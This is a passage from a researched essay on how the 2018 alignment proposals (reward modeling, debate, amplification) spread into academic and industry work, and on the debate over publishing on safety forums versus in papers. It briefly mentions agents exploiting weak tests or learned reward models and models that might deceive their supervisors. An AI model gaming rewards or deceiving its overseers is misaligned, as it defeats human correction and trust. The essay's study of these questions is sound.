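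Direct preference optimization (DPO) made preference training much easier for small university groups, but it doesn't keep the goal separate from the behaviour. Leike and colleagues wanted that separation so that people could inspect and test the reward model by itself. DPO also usually trains on a fixed set of comparisons, whereas the 2018 plan had the user correct the reward model as the agent found loopholes. The recursion is still possible with DPO, because assistants could help a person compare two answers whichever method then used the comparison.

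Another way to replace the reward model is to use *verifiable rewards*, which software assigns by checking a mathematics answer against a known one or by running a program's tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek used such rewards to train its reasoning model R1-Zero in 2025, and avoided a learned reward model partly because the agent might exploit it. An agent can still exploit weak tests, however. The method also requires a check that software can run, and nobody can write one for whether a transit plan is good, so it offers little direct help with the tasks that the 2018 papers were about.

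Recent work combines these methods. *ToolRM* (2025) trains a reward model to compare two responses from an assistant that uses software tools, explain its assessment and pick the better one. This training uses a verifiable reward, based on whether the model picks the right response. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also rewards a model for making the same main points as a human critic. In both language models tested, this worked better than rewarding only the final verdict. Leike and colleagues had listed natural language feedback among their ten approaches, and Ziegler and colleagues had suggested asking people to describe what was wrong with a summary.

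Separate reward models are still standard tools in 2026. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how to train one with the Bradley–Terry formula, using human comparisons that cost two to five dollars each. It also describes using a language model as the judge, which it says is about ten times cheaper and agrees with people 85–90% of the time. The model then makes the decision itself, instead of helping a person make it as proposed in 2018.

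DPO and its relatives seem to be a common choice for smaller projects. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports on ten AI agents that each trained a language model for people to rate. All ten first trained their models to imitate example answers, most often from a collection called Tülu 3. Six then used DPO or one of two similar methods, ORPO and SimPO, on public preference data. One popular set, UltraFeedback, contains judgements by a language model, so "human feedback" can be a misleading name for such training. The agents had at most 16 processors each, so their choices are weak evidence of how the largest companies train their models.

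### Credit for the paper and for the products

RLHF would probably have spread in much the same way without the 2018 paper on reward modeling. The core method dated from 2017 and drew on older academic work, which the OpenAI team credited when it applied the method to language. InstructGPT then showed that a little human feedback could make a small model more useful than one with over a hundred times as many parameters, and ChatGPT brought the result to the public. These results gave researchers with no interest in advanced AI a much better reason to study reward models than a research plan without new experiments did.

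The paper more clearly influenced how people described the work. Ouyang and colleagues took their definition of alignment from it and presented a commercial training method as a step towards supervising systems more capable than people. Leike, who co-wrote both papers, probably had a lot to do with that. He was also involved in the two main experiments with AI critics, so even the little work done on the paper's most original proposal came more from him than from new readers.

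## Whether the academic format widened the readership

The 2018 teams wrote papers when many safety researchers outside the big laboratories published mainly on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, a more selective site that grew out of LessWrong. By 2022 some of these researchers' colleagues had begun to argue that relying on these sites kept useful readers away. One of them, David Krueger, had co-written the reward modeling paper.

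### The dispute over writing papers

Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, made his case in a 2023 LessWrong post aimed at people who worked on AI safety outside both universities and the companies that build large models. He had told some of them that machine-learning venues would bring their work to strangers with valuable expertise, but hadn't persuaded them. According to Celia Ford's December 2025 article in Transformer, *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, they told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and were too busy.

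Krueger blamed incentives and thought funders should make their money conditional on "legible outputs". He also suspected that not publishing protects the people already in a research area, because newcomers have to go through them and nobody with more skill comes along to show that the work is wrong. He said he wasn't accusing anyone of doing this on purpose.

Several people replied that writing papers takes too much time. One of them thought that aiming for a machine-learning conference could halve the useful research on some projects, or reduce it further if it changed what people chose to study. This person argued that climate modellers should mostly talk to other climate modellers in their own jargon, and that good ideas would reach outsiders anyway through academics like Krueger. Another commenter answered that publication is a public good. The writer does the work and strangers get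 most of the benefit, so researchers who consider only their own interests will publish too little. That seems right, but we can't tell from it how many forum posts would be worth turning into papers.

People also disagreed about whether blog posts reach fewer academics. One researcher, who had worked on alignment for two years without publishing a peer-reviewed paper on it, was confident that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than if he had put the same effort into journal papers. When he contacted scientists about their own papers, some said he might be the first person to read them closely, apart from collaborators and referees. But he was unusually active in seeking people out. Another commenter had shown forum articles to machine-learning researchers, who had never heard of the writers and assumed there was a reason for that. Some found too little code or mathematics in the articles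 to judge whether they were wrong.

In 2022, a LessWrong user proposed the easier option of putting the best forum posts on arXiv without submitting them to conferences, which is close to what the 2018 teams did. The user suggested that submitting a text that already looked like a paper might take less than an hour. One reader then submitted an analysis of how a neural network learns, and arXiv's moderators rejected it as a blog post, then rejected a properly typeset version without explanation. A mathematician with 28 papers on arXiv had never had any trouble and usually needed less than 15 minutes. The difference probably depends on how much a text resembles a paper to begin with. One person who did a thorough conversion spent 89 hours on it, after perhaps 20 on the original post, though much of the 89 hours went into new material that improved the argument.

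The most useful evidence in these threads is a forum post about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people optimise for it. Its author and a colleague spent about a hundred hours expanding it into an arXiv paper, which collected 7 citations in its first year and about 50 more by 2022. The colleague had also put two other forum projects on arXiv the year before, and Google had found no citations of either. So a paper can spread a forum idea widely, but the format alone doesn't guarantee readers. The Goodhart paper also contained more than the original post, and nobody knows how many citations the post would have had without it.

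### What machine-learning researchers liked

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns sought the views of the intended readers. They randomly selected researchers who had published at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2021. About 28 of them read or watched eight introductions to AI safety and rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

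Participants rated a series of blog posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt highest. A talk by Gates on what AI researchers think about the future came next, followed by an essay in which Samuel Bowman urged his fellow language researchers to engage with AI safety. A 2019 talk by Paul Christiano on current alignment research came sixth. The two lowest-rated pieces, by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, argued most directly that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Participants often complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear. They wanted to hear from AI researchers and to see empirical evidence.

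This was a small pilot, and people who agree to work through eight pieces on AI safety are probably more curious about it than most of their colleagues. Everyone also received the pieces in the same order, so the early ones may have influenced opinions of the later ones. Gates's own talk was among the eight pieces Gates was rating. More importantly for the 2018 papers, all eight were essays, blog posts or talks, so the study can't show that researchers prefer papers to posts. It does suggest that they care who is speaking and how technical the argument is, and that a blog post can do well on both counts.

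By that standard, the amplification paper's experiments and emphasis on training signals were good choices. Readers in the pilot might have preferred the paper to Christiano's talk, but nobody asked them to compare the two.

A commenter on the results warned that if the best-liked introductions say least about catastrophe, they may attract people who then work on something less relevant to it. Something similar happened with the 2018 proposals. Language researchers adopted the parts that raised accuracy and mostly left out the parts that mattered only if a model might deceive its supervisor.

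### How the safety community looked from outside

A familiar format may not help much if readers distrust the people using it. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. Machine-learning researchers may have distrusted the 2018 papers less than they would have distrusted a forum post, since the papers came from OpenAI and DeepMind, whose other work they already read.

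The lack of peer review probably did the papers little harm with the same readers. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety organisation FAR.AI, pointed out that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter by the time of a conference. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, another safety organisation, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Review matters more to people who search for evidence systematically. In the arXiv thread, a former research consultant recalled that the summaries they prepared for governments and companies almost never included anything missing from Google Scholar and similar indexes. Those indexes include preprints but often omit forum posts, though stricter databases such as Web of Science can omit preprints too.

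Ford's article relies on interviews with a handful of people, one of them anonymous. It includes a disclosure that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, the largest donor in the field Ford criticises. In the comments on Transformer, some readers called the criticism out of date. One mentioned a £15 million grant programme that the UK AI Security Institute had used to court traditional academics. The same reader claimed, without giving figures, that most participants in MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, now publish at a main conference.

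In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in First Monday in 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton study the AI safety community from the outside. They examine its forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that these both produce knowledge and draw in people who share the community's values and then take jobs in companies, universities and government. Ahmed and her colleagues imagine an undergraduate who reads about AI risk in a student group, takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers she found on the community's forums.

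If that picture is accurate, a university address is weak evidence of an outside reader. The student may look like an academic who came across the debate paper on her own, when the community introduced her to it. But if everyone who takes up an idea counts as a member of the community, no idea can spread beyond it. Identifying outside readers requires looking at how particular researchers came to the work, and in what order.

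The editors of the same journal issue doubt that mainstream computer science is neutral either. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes their claim that a small group of industrialists limits what researchers can say in the field's publications. That limit would have affected papers from OpenAI and DeepMind less than most, so their reception may be a poor guide to how the field would receive an independent safety researcher's paper.

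### Readers who already knew the authors

The ideas often spread because the researchers behind them changed jobs. Jan Leike took a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory at the Australian National University. According to Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, he then spent four years at DeepMind working on human feedback. He took that work to OpenAI, where he was a team lead for InstructGPT, and later to Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving took debate from OpenAI to DeepMind and then to the UK AI Security Institute. Krueger brought the reward modeling agenda into a university and later co-wrote a long critique of RLHF.

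The connection with New York University grew more gradually. Ethan Perez thanked Bowman in his 2019 paper on quoted sentences, and by 2022 they were working together on debate. In 2023 Bowman was dividing his time between NYU and Anthropic, and in 2024 both were on Khan and colleagues' team. Bowman thus started as a language researcher who helped a colleague with a paper, and only later presented debate as his own main agenda.

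Most of the research that made serious use of debate or amplification has a similar connection somewhere.

| Research | Known tie to the 2018 authors or to safety organisations |
|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues on quoted sentences, 2019 | Comments from Irving and Krueger |
| Kovařík and Carey on debate as a game, 2019 | Both worked at the Future of Humanity Institute |
| Möhn on amplification with an unreliable overseer | Funding from Christiano |
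| Perez and colleagues on splitting questions, 2020 | Comments from Christiano, fellowship from Open Philanthropy |
| Khan and colleagues' debate trial, 2024 | Co-authors at Anthropic and several safety organisations |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues' debate protocols | Irving is a co-author |
| Rahman and colleagues' trial on COVID-19 claims, 2025 | One co-author had led the NYU trial of 2023 |
| Liu and colleagues' trial of manipulative styles, 2026 | None known |

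Safety funding explains less of this than personal contact does. Technology companies and the US government helped pay for both the 2019 experiments and the first NYU debate study. Ford reports that Open Philanthropy has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for transformative AI, including universities, so later academic work on these proposals may be more likely to have safety funding.

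A personal connection doesn't prove that the debate paper was unimportant. An acknowledgement only shows that Perez and Irving were in touch before publication, and Perez might have read the debate paper first and written to Irving because of it. Irving could comment usefully on someone's draft partly because he had already written down his own proposal.

In two cases it is clearer that reading came first. Chen, Li and Xun joined the paper on prover-estimator debate by repairing its proof, and the Brown University researchers were responding partly to Irving and Askell's 2019 article. Both groups had something more specific to respond to than the 2018 proposals, since Chen, Li and Xun had a theorem to check and Irving and Askell had described experiments that an outsider could run. The Brown study, which took seven years to appear, is still the best evidence that academic writing about debate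 reached people who had no connection with its authors.

The two groups also meet at workshops, which tend to be held around academic conferences. FAR.AI's *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) gathered more than 300 researchers just before NeurIPS. Bowman had presented his version of debate at an alignment workshop two years earlier. If a language researcher met him there and later cited the 2018 debate paper, the citation would look the same in a database as one from a researcher who had found the paper by searching.

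### A conference paper, three preprints and a forum report

Christiano published on these subjects in three formats. The 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, which he wrote with Leike and others, went through peer review at NeurIPS. The 2018 papers were preprints. In 2020, he and Beth Barnes reported on OpenAI's debates between people only on the Alignment Forum.

The peer-reviewed 2017 paper supplied the basic method for InstructGPT, whereas later papers on language models cited the 2018 reward modeling paper mostly for its definitions and aims. Peer review need not explain this difference, because the 2017 paper contained a working algorithm and the 2018 paper contained a research plan. A researcher choosing between them in 2019 would have used the algorithm whether or not it had been peer reviewed.

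The forum report is some evidence that format does not matter very much. It introduced cross-examination, the technique behind the main proof in *Debate is efficient with your time*, which also cites the report alongside the 2018 preprint as a source for debate in general. All four of that paper's references on AI debate are to the forum or to arXiv, although one of the cited papers had by then appeared at ICML. Its other three references, all on complexity theory, are to a journal and to conference proceedings. Two of its co-authors, both established theorists at universities, were evidently willing to build on a forum post.

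However, their coauthor Irving had worked on debate at OpenAI and didn't need to search for the report. The same is true of the later work by Irving, Jonah Brown-Cohen and others on obfuscated arguments, a problem that Barnes and Christiano had also described on a forum in 2020. A theorist who knew nobody in the safety community would have been much less likely to find either text. This roughly fits Krueger's idea of a moat, although anyone could read the posts for free.

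These examples don't show how much the form affected readership, because usefulness and timing also differed. The 2017 method was published two years before OpenAI applied it to language models, and several teams had improved it by the time ChatGPT made it famous. The forum report came out when few people were working on debate. The debate researchers also chose the form to suit the content, since a finished algorithm is easier to get through peer review than a report on what went wrong in some informal debates.

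The three 2018 papers offer a slightly cleaner comparison because they share a format, a year and much the same network of authors. Yet reward modeling became an industry standard, debate led to a modest line of experiments and theorems, and hardly anyone trained a model by amplification. The shared format can't explain these differences, but it could have raised the readership of all three. Estimating by how much would require knowing how many people would have read the same proposals as forum posts.

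### Waiting for better language models

A simpler explanation for the slow response is that there was little to do with the proposals until language models improved. Leike gave a version of it on LessWrong in July 2023, soon after OpenAI announced its new alignment team in *Introducing Superalignment*, when a reader asked about debate and similar methods. His best guess at why there was so little news was that people weren't very interested in more toy tasks or more experiments with only human participants, and that language models hadn't been good enough to do much beyond writing critiques. OpenAI had tried a little of this with early versions of GPT-4.

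The dates mostly support him. The NYU group still had to hire people to write arguments in 2022, and the first clear benefit from debate between language models came only with GPT-4 Turbo. Multi-agent debate appeared in the same period, mostly among people with no interest in supervising AI. Better models seem to have prompted both kinds of research, regardless of the format of the 2018 papers.

Christiano said something similar about amplification in the same discussion. He regretted his work on splitting up tasks with GPT-3, which he now considered premature.

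But Leike was explaining why one reader had heard so little, which is a slightly different question from why academics did so little. He added that most people working on these methods rarely posted on the forums, so some of the missing research may have existed inside companies. According to Ford, OpenAI and DeepMind have become stricter since about 2022 about what their staff may publish. A former OpenAI employee told her that legal, policy and communications staff checked papers closely for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start.

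Two kinds of work also did not depend on good language models, so they were possible from the beginning. Theorists needed only the 2018 proof, but for several years Kovařík and Carey were almost the only ones to publish on debate. Few social scientists took up Irving and Askell's offer either, although the experiments needed only human debaters. Leike remarked that people weren't interested in human-only experiments, but this doesn't explain why. Social scientists may not have seen what such an experiment would contribute to their own field, or may never have come across an article in a machine-learning journal.

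Better models also created a new problem for universities, because they took far more hardware to train. Ford notes that a few graphics processors were enough to train a language model in 2018, while a frontier model in 2025 needed more than 100,000. An academic can still run a debate between commercial models by sending them prompts, which is how most of the recent trials worked. Training models to debate, or repeating the amplification cycle several times, takes much more computing power and more access to the model than companies usually give outsiders. In 2023, Christiano thought it made sense to promote work on decomposition less to researchers outside the laboratories, because that work gains so much from scale.
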